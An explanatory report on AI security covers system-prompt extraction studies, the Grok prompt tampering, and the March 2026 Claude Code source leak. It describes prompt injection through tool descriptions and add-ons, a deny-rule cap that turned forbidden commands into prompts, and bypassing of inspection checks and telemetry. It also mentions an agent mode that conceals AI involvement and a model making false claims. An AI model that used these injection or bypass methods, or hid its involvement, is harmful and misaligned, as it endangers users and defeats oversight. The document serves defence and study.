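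*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) measured how often models reveal a secret in their system prompt after being told not to. It tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model got a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even in poetry, translations or games. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk the model into printing the code. The agent succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, and the other 17 were unusable for the test. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, usually French.

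A success means only that a model revealed its secret once, possibly after many attempts. The catalogue also includes many cheap and niche models, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number than a meaningless code. Still, a company that puts a secret in a prompt needs the model to withhold it every time.

Finished products protect their prompts no better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried known extraction questions on 1,200 applications across six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They asked developers to confirm the results where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content came back in at least seven of ten attempts and two reviewers agreed. More than 80% of the applications on each platform leaked their prompts. About 52% of the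 leaked prompts contained an instruction not to disclose them.

Telling a model not to reveal its system prompt does little to keep the prompt secret. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, planted known prompts in four leading models and scored how closely an attacker's reconstruction matched the original in meaning. A plain order not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score by about 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A long description of known extraction tricks lowered the average to 0.587, but much of the content was still recoverable.

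Zheng and colleagues also report extracting the prompts of all 41 commercial models they tried, but for 68% of the models they recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Some of those models may have had no long hidden prompt to find. They got the actual wording only from xAI's Grok. From the others they got a description of the rules, which is often all an attacker needs. OWASP points out that ordinary use can reveal many of the same rules.

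### A bank's password and its transfer limit

OWASP therefore advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. They should assume that users will read it and that the model will sometimes fail to follow it.

Suppose a customer extracts the whole prompt of a bank's assistant. The prompt contains the password to the accounts database, which the assistant needs to look up balances, and a rule that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day.

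The password is the serious leak. If the customer can reach the database over the network, they can log in directly. Because the assistant uses the same password to answer every customer's questions, the password probably gives access to every customer's records. Changing it later doesn't recover records the customer has already copied.

The bank may well print the transfer limit in its terms, so the limit is not much of a secret. The mistake is relying on the model to enforce it. A customer who has never seen the prompt can ask to transfer $7,000 and argue when the assistant refuses. Serpa and colleagues recall a visitor who, without needing a copy of the instructions for a car dealership's chatbot, told it to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot then accepted an offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe.

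The bank should keep the password in a vault, a service that stores credentials and releases them only to approved programs. When a customer asks for a balance, the model produces a tool call. The tool code then fetches the password from the vault, queries the database and returns only the balance. The model never receives the password, so no prompt can extract it from the model. The tool code should also take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model's request. Otherwise, a customer could prompt the model to look up someone else's account.

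The limit belongs in server code that runs on every transfer. If the customer has already sent $3,000 today and the model requests another $4,000, the code calculates a total of $7,000 and blocks the transfer, whatever the customer has said to the model. The prompt can still mention the limit so that the assistant can explain it.

Real prompts occasionally contain credentials. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6% of the applications that leaked, or about 17. The developer of a popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted it could use the service at the developer's expense. Another 2.9% of these applications exposed developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and 4.7% exposed private documents.

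### What Anthropic and xAI publish

A company that has moved its secrets out of the prompt can show the prompt to everyone. Anthropic has done this for its Claude chat apps since August 2024, and it keeps the older versions online as well. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, confirms that Anthropic was still doing so in September 2026, but not for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. (Outsiders have recovered some of Claude Code's prompts by taking apart the program that Anthropic distributes.)

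Even for the chat apps, the public text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in chats with web search. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, notes that descriptions of the model's tools were also missing from the published prompts. Those are the parts an attacker would most want, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show that publishing everything would be safe.

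xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot and for the Grok account that answers users on the social network X. The files are still public, but xAI's GitHub page showed in September 2026 that the company had last updated them on 18 November 2025. They are therefore a poor guide to what Grok receives today. That may be why Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

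In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no system prompts published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba for their leading chat systems. OpenAI's main form of transparency is its *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document on how its models should behave, in which it promises to disclose more when system messages significantly change that behaviour. Willison (2025) got the same prompt text for ChatGPT's study mode in several ways and concluded that OpenAI mostly does not try to stop people from seeing its prompts.

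### Grok's altered prompt

xAI began publishing its prompts because of an incident in which someone had changed one. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to the company's statement in Neowin (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began telling users about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that these statements appeared in answers to questions that had nothing to do with the subject, and that the problem lasted a few hours.

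Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and the company did not name the person. It promised a review that employees could not skip, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The harm came entirely from the ability to edit the prompt. If the same person had only read it and posted it online, Grok's answers would have stayed the same. Hiding the prompt would not have prevented the change, because the person already had access to it.

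Publishing a system prompt helps only if the published text matches the one in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed them partly on a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison suggested that it automate this.

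### What an attacker gains from reading the prompt

A known prompt can still help someone attack a product, and one controlled experiment suggests that it can help a lot. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu et al., 2025) studied coding agents that a user has connected to a malicious tool. The tool's description contains a prompt injection meant to make the agent run a harmful command, whatever the user has asked for. The researchers used leaked prompts to simulate five commercial agents, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second model wrote a malicious description, tested it, and rewrote it over up to 20 rounds.

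The experiment compared three conditions, in which the model that wrote the descriptions had no access to the agent's prompt, had a related version that was already public, or had the exact prompt. Each figure below is the share of 100 test cases in which the agent ran the command.

| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related public version | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
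| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Knowing roughly what the prompt contained more than tripled the attacker's average success rate. The attacker could imitate the style of the agent's own tools and, after a refusal, look up which rule had probably caused it. This is evidence against the view that prompts are harmless to reveal.

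Companies also have little reason to guard the latest version of a prompt once an older one is out, since the related version worked as well as the exact one. The exact prompt did worse against Copilot, which suggests that chance played a large part in each search. Xie and colleagues designed their method around reading the prompt, so the first column may understate what an attacker could do with a method designed to work without it. Even without the prompt, the attack on Cline succeeded 61% of the time, which is far too often for a company to rely on keeping the prompt secret.

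Knowing the names of the user and the model helps an attacker less than knowing how the agent decides to use its tools. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested injections that addressed the user and the model by name. Correct names raised the success rate by 4.1%, from a baseline of 12.69%, and wrong guesses slightly lowered it.

Leaked prompts can also help an attacker find weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found workflow details, such as tool names and the inputs those tools expect, in 5.1% of the leaking applications. They cite a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use details from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal files containing sensitive settings.

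The lasting fix is to change the tool itself so that it won't send private files anywhere. Knowing the tool's name is then of little use to an attacker. But developers don't find every flaw before attackers do, and nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. Keeping the prompt hidden may give developers extra time to fix flaws, which is a good reason to leave unnecessary details out of it.

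For a small developer, the prompt may also be most of the product. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered contained the application's core instructions, enough for someone to build a copy. Such a leak is a commercial loss even when no customer is at risk, and moving passwords to a vault does not prevent it.

### The rules of separate filters

Secrecy makes more sense for safety filters that run outside the model. A filter's rules and its threshold, the score at which it blocks a request, can be kept out of the text the model reads, so nobody can get the model to recite them. An outsider has to infer them from what the filter blocks.

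How long that takes depends on how freely the attacker can experiment. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested a check that raises an alarm based on how confident a text classifier is in its answer. Some attackers did not know about the check, some knew that it read confidence and worded their text accordingly, and some could also query the model's probabilities and search for wording that worked. The search did not use the alarm's threshold, so limiting access to the probabilities would have stopped it but hiding the threshold would not.

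Every refusal also gives an attacker some information, so a company can gain time by refusing with the same brief message and watching for people who keep trying. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does this for attempts to extract prompts. It checks each question alone and then looks for groups of similar questions in the same session, because a request for "guidelines" followed by one for their "precise wording" is more suspicious than either alone. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary use, the filter caught 91% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Nayan and colleagues assume that each attacker stays within one session, so they did not test attackers who spread their questions over many accounts.

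A leaked copy of a filter would remove most of this advantage. As with stolen weights, the attacker could test attempts in private and send the company only the one that passed. Once the company learns of the leak, it can quickly move a threshold, but if the filter is a trained model, its weaknesses may remain until the company retrains or replaces it.

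## Agent code and feature flags: the Claude Code source leak of March 2026

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Outsiders could study the checks that control which commands the agent may run on a customer's computer, and they found dozens of features that Anthropic had not yet released.

### How the code got out

Programmers write an agent like Claude Code in many files, with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a tool called a bundler packs the files into scrambled code that still runs but that people can barely read. When the program crashes, the error message points to a spot in the scrambled code, which doesn't help an engineer much. A source map links each spot back to the original line. Companies routinely use source maps for debugging, but anyone who gets one can use it to undo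 the scrambling.

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Version 2.1.88, published on 30 or 31 March, included a source map that pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, which anyone could download. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the archive held nearly 2,000 files. InfoQ (2026) explains that Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, produces source maps by default. A publisher can keep them out of a package by listing the files to exclude or the only files to include, and can check the package's contents with a trial run before release.

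Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the map and posted about it on X. Anthropic promptly removed the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times. The Slop News, quoting a statement to TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's takedown notice against the copies affected more GitHub pages than intended because the copy it named was linked to Anthropic's own public Claude Code page. Anthropic withdrew most of the notices, keeping only those against one page and 96 copies of it.

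Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes Anthropic as calling the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them, which would mean that the safeguards failed to prevent the leak. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. A company that has two such similar leaks in 13 months should design its scaffold on the assumption that outsiders will eventually read it.

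### What outsiders gained

The leak exposed the part of Claude Code that runs on the customer's machine, including more than 40 tools for jobs such as reading files and running commands, the permission checks on those tools, and the code that manages the agent's memory. It did not include the model's weights, its training data, customers' data or any credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*.

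Every customer already had this program in scrambled form. According to Axios, outside developers had reverse-engineered it before, and Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice. The leak added readable names, the engineers' comments, references to internal problem reports, and code that Anthropic had switched off in the public version. Paz also worried that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces might help a sophisticated attacker work out how the company deploys its models. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought the code gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions but no foolproof way to break them.

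### A deny rule that turned into a question

Claude Code runs commands with the user's access to the computer, so a bad command can delete files or send passwords to a stranger. Users can limit this risk with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule requires approval every time, and a deny rule blocks the command.

On 2 April, two days after news of the leak broke, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) described a case in which deny rules failed. A single line can chain many commands, and Claude Code is supposed to check each one against the rules. Very long lines had been freezing the interface, so Anthropic's engineers capped the checks at 50 commands. When a line had more, the program skipped the individual checks and asked the user whether to go ahead.

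The reason given for the cap in a code comment was that "legitimate user commands don't split that wide". That is probably true of commands people type, but in a coding agent the model writes the commands, and it may be following build instructions in a project the user has just downloaded from a stranger.

The program can reasonably ask the user about a command for which the user has made no rule, but it should refuse one the user has already forbidden. Anthropic's engineers used asking as the fallback in both cases. In Adversa AI's test, the program refused a forbidden command when it was given alone but offered to run it as part of a chain that exceeded the cap.

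Adversa AI calls the failure silent, which is a slight exaggeration. The user did see a prompt saying that the line had too many parts to check, but not that one of their own deny rules applied. In automated jobs, nobody is there to read the prompt, and according to Adversa AI, the program may approve the command automatically.

Adversa AI blames the cap on the cost of tokens. Some of Claude Code's checks did use a model. In *An Evening with Claude (Code)*, Chester (2025) saw an earlier version send commands to Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to look for extra commands hidden inside them. But Adversa AI itself points out that comparing a command with a list of forbidden ones is "cheap string matching". The program could have checked every part of a command against the list and skipped only the expensive analysis. The leaked code contained a newer command parser that checked the deny rules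 first, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public version.

Users had protections besides the deny rule. SecurityWeek reports that the model refused to run some obviously malicious commands in Adversa AI's tests, although Adversa AI warned that a command disguised as a routine build step might get past the model too. Users could turn on a sandbox, which Anthropic says isolates commands from the network and the file system. A sandbox that blocks unknown internet addresses would stop a command from sending a password to one of them, even if the deny rule and the model had both failed to block the command.

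### When the fix shipped

The date of the fix is uncertain. In a note added on 4 April, Adversa AI wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, and quoted a phrase from the release notes about deny rules weakening when the program fails to parse a command. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates that version to 1 April, the day before Adversa AI published its report. But the phrase comes from an item about PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows, while the flaw Adversa AI reported was in the handling of Bash, a different command language.

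Several later entries concern Bash. On 9 April Anthropic fixed a bug of the same kind, which turned deny rules into prompts for certain chained commands that included a change of folder. On 17 April it made deny rules recognise forbidden commands wrapped inside other commands. No entry up to 18 April mentions the cap of 50. Anthropic may have fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90 without listing it, or in a later release.

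Neither Adversa AI nor SecurityWeek reported that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim.

### Flaws found before the leak

The leak probably helped Adversa AI find the flaw, though it did not create it. Its report cites line numbers, an internal ticket and an unused parser, which would have been hard to recover from scrambled code. Even so, researchers had been finding serious flaws in Claude Code for months without the leaked source.

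Chester, who works for the security firm SpecterOps, found one in a single evening in October 2025. Chester used a tool to partly untangle the scrambled public file and got around a check that shut the program down when someone tried to inspect it while it ran. Chester then found the function that approves or refuses commands and called it directly, which allowed ideas to be tested immediately, without prompting the model and waiting.

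The weak point was a text-editing command that has its own small language. Claude Code's checks missed some of the ways this command can write to files, so a prompt injection could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Chester first contacted Anthropic on 24 October, and the company released a fix on 31 October.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws that they found for the security company Check Point by reading Anthropic's public documentation and watching the program's network traffic. All three involved settings files that come with a downloaded project:

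- The files could contain commands that ran automatically once the user had accepted a vaguely worded warning.
- They could approve their own connections to outside tools, so that commands ran before the user had time to answer the warning.
- They could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, along with the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's service. A stolen key could give access to files shared by a whole team.

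Anthropic took 19 to 61 days to fix each of these flaws, and Check Point published the details in February 2026, after the last fix.

Deny rules had also failed before. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) described how Claude Code could open a forbidden file through a symbolic link, a shortcut to the file. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reported a similar failure.

Leaked scaffold code also goes out of date. Chester found a blog post based on the source map from Claude Code's early release, but by October the program had changed so much that the post was only a starting point. Anthropic listed 23 releases between 25 March and 18 April 2026. An attacker with the March code has a good guide to the product's general design, but has to check whether any given weakness still exists.

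### Agents whose code is public

If a coding agent's safety depended on keeping its code secret, agents with public code would be at serious risk. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 coding agents in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* and classed 27 as open-source, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Their count also includes Claude Code, which they studied from an unofficial public copy of code recovered from a source map.

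For each agent, the researchers tried to establish whether it had each of ten kinds of security mechanism and whether that mechanism was on by default. They could not settle 53% of these questions for the closed products and 16% for those with available code. Customers of closed products may therefore be unable to tell whether a protection exists.

Zhu and colleagues then tested six agents, all with available code, on 23 programming tasks. All six ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers planted harmful steps, usually disguised as routine chores, in places such as project documents and tool descriptions, and compared results with each protection switched on and off. Automatic checks recorded which harmful effects occurred and how much of the legitimate work succeeded.

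| Protection | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Work done, off | Work done, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on folders and files | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
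| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

Each protection was tested on its own tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. Lists of forbidden commands did very well. In Claude Code, they cut harmful effects from 40% to 5%, which suggests that deny rules are worth having when the program enforces them.

Lists of allowed commands left a large gap in protection. In one trial, the agent Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program, but the model then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Network isolation stopped almost every attack but also stopped legitimate work that needed the internet.

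The average for folder limits combines very different results. The limits reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but made no difference in Claude Code, where 39 of 40 harmful effects occurred with or without them. Codex CLI's result shows that a protection can be effective even when anyone can read how it works. Claude Code's failure is not evidence that the leak did damage, because the planted instructions did not depend on knowledge of its source code.

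Zhu and colleagues did not test closed agents or have skilled attackers search the code for new flaws, so they did not measure how much such an attacker gains from reading it.

Attacks on real users have also succeeded without access to secret code. Agent Skills is a public format for add-ons, which are folders of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and several dozen products now use it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the format's worst weaknesses to its design. A user's single approval gives an add-on lasting permissions, and the format neither separates the add-on's instructions from ordinary data nor limits it to the access it declares. The paper cites a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 add-ons, and another in July that reached more than 1.7 million installations.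 The format could not have been kept secret, because outside developers need to know it to write add-ons.

### Attackers and defenders reading the same code

After a leak, attackers and defenders can start reading the code at the same time, but attackers have less to do. They need to find only one flaw, and they can keep it secret. Defenders have to find the flaw and report it, the company has to fix it, and customers have to install the fix. Claude Code's automatic updates shorten the last step for most users, but organisations that install updates by hand remain exposed for longer.

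Adversa AI's first report advised companies on what to do "until Anthropic deploys a fix", so Adversa evidently believed that the flaw was still open when it published the report, which attackers could also read. Check Point waited until Anthropic had fixed all three flaws it had found before publishing. Whether early discovery helps the public therefore depends partly on when the discoverer publishes.

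A company that plans to release source code can first look for flaws and remove unfinished work. Anthropic had no time to do this, so the first days after the leak were the most dangerous. Over time, outside scrutiny probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided the company keeps fixing what people find. Anthropic repaired Claude Code's permission checks several times between 8 and 17 April, but it had also been fixing such problems before the leak and did not attribute these repairs to the leak.

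On this evidence, the leak mainly sped up the discovery of a flaw that was already putting customers at risk. The leak could have done more harm if an attacker had found the flaw first and kept it secret. A company can reduce that danger by paying outsiders to examine its code before any leak.

### What the feature flags revealed

Axios reported dozens of feature flags for functions that appeared complete but that Anthropic had not released. The bundler had set these flags to "false" in the public version, so an ordinary user could not turn the functions on, but the source code still showed what the functions were for.

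One of them, Kairos, would keep the agent working in the background, with a companion process called autoDream that tidies its stored memories. Another, Ultraplan, would send demanding planning work to the cloud. *Inside Claude Code* also describes an "undercover mode", which lets the agent contribute to public software projects without showing that an AI was involved. Maintainers may well object, but knowing about the mode does not help anyone break into Claude Code.

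The leak showed competitors Anthropic's plans, and the company cannot undo that. Some of those plans would soon have become public anyway. Buddy, a small animated creature that watches the user write code, appeared in the product on 1 April, and by 10 April Anthropic's release notes mentioned Ultraplan as an existing command. *Inside Claude Code* lists a voice interface among the hidden functions, but the release notes had mentioned voice input on 25 March, before the leak.

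The code also contained the names of unreleased models, including Capybara and Numbat. Capybara was no longer much of a secret. Nolan notes that days earlier Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of the model.

A more embarrassing internal figure showed that one version of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. *Inside Claude Code* takes this as a sign that the newer model jumps to conclusions. The numbers are hard to interpret without a description of the test. They could hurt sales or help customers choose a model, but they don't give an attacker access to anything.

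### Switches that affect security

A flag can become a security problem if it lets someone turn on a function before its checks are ready. For example, Anthropic added an openly announced, opt-in PowerShell preview on 26 March. Six days later, the company fixed four problems in the preview's permission handling, including the weakened deny rules. Anyone who had turned the preview on before then had been running it with the weaker checks. People who use a leak to enable a hidden function take the same kind of risk, and the company may not know that anyone is using it.

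Flags that turn off a check are more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues tested automatic approval, a mode in which the agent stops asking for permission. When a separate model reviewed each request, 29.2% of the planted harmful effects occurred, compared with 95.6% under automatic approval. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work in this mode, which is why people use it.

The names of such switches are usually public, so hiding them offers little protection. Who can flip them matters more. A user who turns off approvals on their own machine has at least chosen to do so. In the second Check Point flaw, a stranger could turn them off for the user through project files, using settings that Anthropic had publicly documented. Anthropic fixed the flaw by requiring the user's approval regardless of those settings. The company should enforce message limits and restrictions on paid features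 on its servers, like the bank's transfer limit, so that changing a flag in a copied program does not bypass them.

### Decoys and hidden alarms

Some defences do depend on secrecy. For example, a company could add fake tools to the list that its agent sends to the model. No legitimate task requires these decoys, so a call to one suggests that somebody is probing the system. The decoys could also mislead a competitor that records the agent's traffic to imitate the agent. Once outsiders know which tools are fake, they can avoid calling them and delete them from the recordings.

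Claude Code had similar hidden defences, but they did little to stop Chester. Chester needed one line of code to bypass the check that shut the program down under inspection. That check also encouraged Chester to keep looking, because it suggested that Anthropic had something worth protecting. Whenever the program blocked a command, it sent Anthropic a short report identifying the check involved but not the command. These reports might have exposed an attacker who didn't know about them, but Chester spotted them in the network traffic and stopped them.

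A company can replace leaked decoys in its next release, but if the new ones are also in the program on customers' machines, someone can find them again. It would be better to create decoys on the company's servers and give different customers different ones. Even then, decoys can only help detect an attack, so the real tools still need proper permission checks in case an attacker recognises the fakes.

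### Malware in fake copies

The clearest harm to outsiders came from the publicity. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler found a GitHub page offering a copy of the leaked code, advertised as a working version with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. The download installed Vidar, which steals information from the victim's computer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through that computer. Before its removal, the page appeared near the top of the results in Google searches for the leaked code. The researchers found the same material under a second account.

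The criminals needed only a famous name and people willing to run a program from an unknown source, so they did not have to understand Claude Code or find a flaw in it. The product's popularity was already a useful lure, as fake installation pages for the ordinary version had also turned up in Google results. People who want the ordinary version can go to Anthropic's website, but those looking for an "unlocked" copy had no official download to compare it with. Help Net Security relayed the researchers' advice not to download, build or run any such copy.

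## How much capability is copied along with an agent's scaffold

While criminals were passing off malware as Claude Code, programmers were building real substitutes for it. Sigrid Jin, a developer and heavy user of Claude Code, began rewriting it in Python within hours of the leak, using AI coding agents for much of the work. A version in Rust followed, and the project became known as Claw Code.

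### What the rebuilt versions could do

The Rust version is a working program. *Claw Code*, a promotional listing, describes an agent with 19 tools that reads a project's code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it has finished. This list of features doesn't show how often the agent completes a task correctly.

Claw Code does not include a model. Its installation guide tells users to supply an API key from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who runs it with a Claude model is still Anthropic's customer, so Anthropic can filter their requests and close their account. Anyone who wants to escape those safeguards has to find another model.

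People could already run Claude Code with other models without rebuilding it. Liu and Han connected six models from other companies to the ordinary program through a compatibility layer (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026). The leak gave competitors readable code to study and modify, but they were also copying features that any user can see. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents, including a circulated copy of Claude Code, and found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks (points where users can attach their own commands) and could import its sessions and settings.

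### How a scaffold improves the results

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, divides a scaffold's work among three procedures: C builds the model's input text, U carries out the model's actions, and T determines when to stop. Better versions of these procedures can improve results without changing the model's weights.

Among other things, C tells the model which tools it has. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied one part of a scaffold at a time with four open-weight models. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that an agent must fix well enough to pass hidden tests. The smallest model solved 25.2% of the tasks with ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, but only 10.2% with a bare command line, where it kept calling tools that did not exist.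 The largest model did slightly better with the command line alone, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command.

C must also fit a long task into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. A scaffold can replace old command outputs with short placeholders, or ask the model to summarise earlier steps. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this compression raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 percentage points, because 78.7% of the runs without it exceeded the window. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was only 2.7 points. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Claude Code first shortens stored tool outputs and then summarises the recent session. If necessary, it compresses the whole conversation and adds back recently used files and active plans.

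A scaffold can also split the work among subagents, separate runs of a model that each handle part of the task with a fresh history. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate an existing program from scratch. Subagents designed for that job, including one that compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by 5.91 points. Subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered it. Compression also lowered it by 4.86 points, probably because it removed details that the agent later needed.

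Finally, the scaffold returns errors to the model so that it can try again. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, examined 192 responses to errors and found that the model had initiated 180 of them. Recovery usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the error in a usable form. A minimal scaffold called PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs stalled on a command that never finished, so the model never received an error to fix. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue when a length limit cuts off its response. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them earned at least some credit.

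### Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

Newer releases of a scaffold don't always solve more tasks with the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, running each twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same Qwen model. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. Token use per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

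METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, compared commercial scaffolds with its own in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It scored each scaffold by the length of task, in human working time, that an agent using it can complete about half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results, essentially a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings.

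The test may have put the commercial products at a disadvantage. They were designed for users who check in on the work, but METR ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed one anyway. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex. But giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Liu and Han tested a weak and a strong model, each with a plain and an elaborate scaffold. The plain scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, a public program that gives the model only a command line. The elaborate one is Claude Code. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified each combination solved, averaged over one to three runs.

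| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Change from using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (weaker) | 14.0 | 10.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (stronger) | 37.0 | 36.3 | −0.7 |
| Change from using the stronger model | +23.0 | +25.8 | |

On average, the stronger model adds about 24 tasks and the more elaborate scaffold, Claude Code, subtracts about 2. That difference of 2 doesn't show that Claude Code makes models worse, because repeating a run changed the outcome of about 6 of the 45 tasks. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points behind mini-SWE-agent with the Qwen model and 2 points ahead with Opus. A rival who ran the weaker model in Claude Code would not get close to Opus's performance.

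However, the rival might pay more to run the copied scaffold than a public one. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, a public scaffold, with no detectable difference in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise found that three scaffolds differed by at most 8 points in success but by as much as 40 times in tokens per solved task.

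Public leaderboards can make scaffolds look more important than they are. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex on one leaderboard. But teams choose their own combinations of model and scaffold, and many models appear with only one scaffold, so the two effects are hard to separate. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14%, and particular pairings for the remaining 5%.

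Bulut's estimates are imprecise, and the scaffold's share of the variation could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The estimates also depend on which models people submitted. If a leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong models, differences between models will account for more of the variation, even if a better scaffold would help each model by the same amount.

### When the scaffold makes a large difference

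Li and colleagues found much larger effects on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in OpenHands, a public scaffold, but only 30% in PI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands. Each result comes from one scored run per task, but Claude's difference of 17 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

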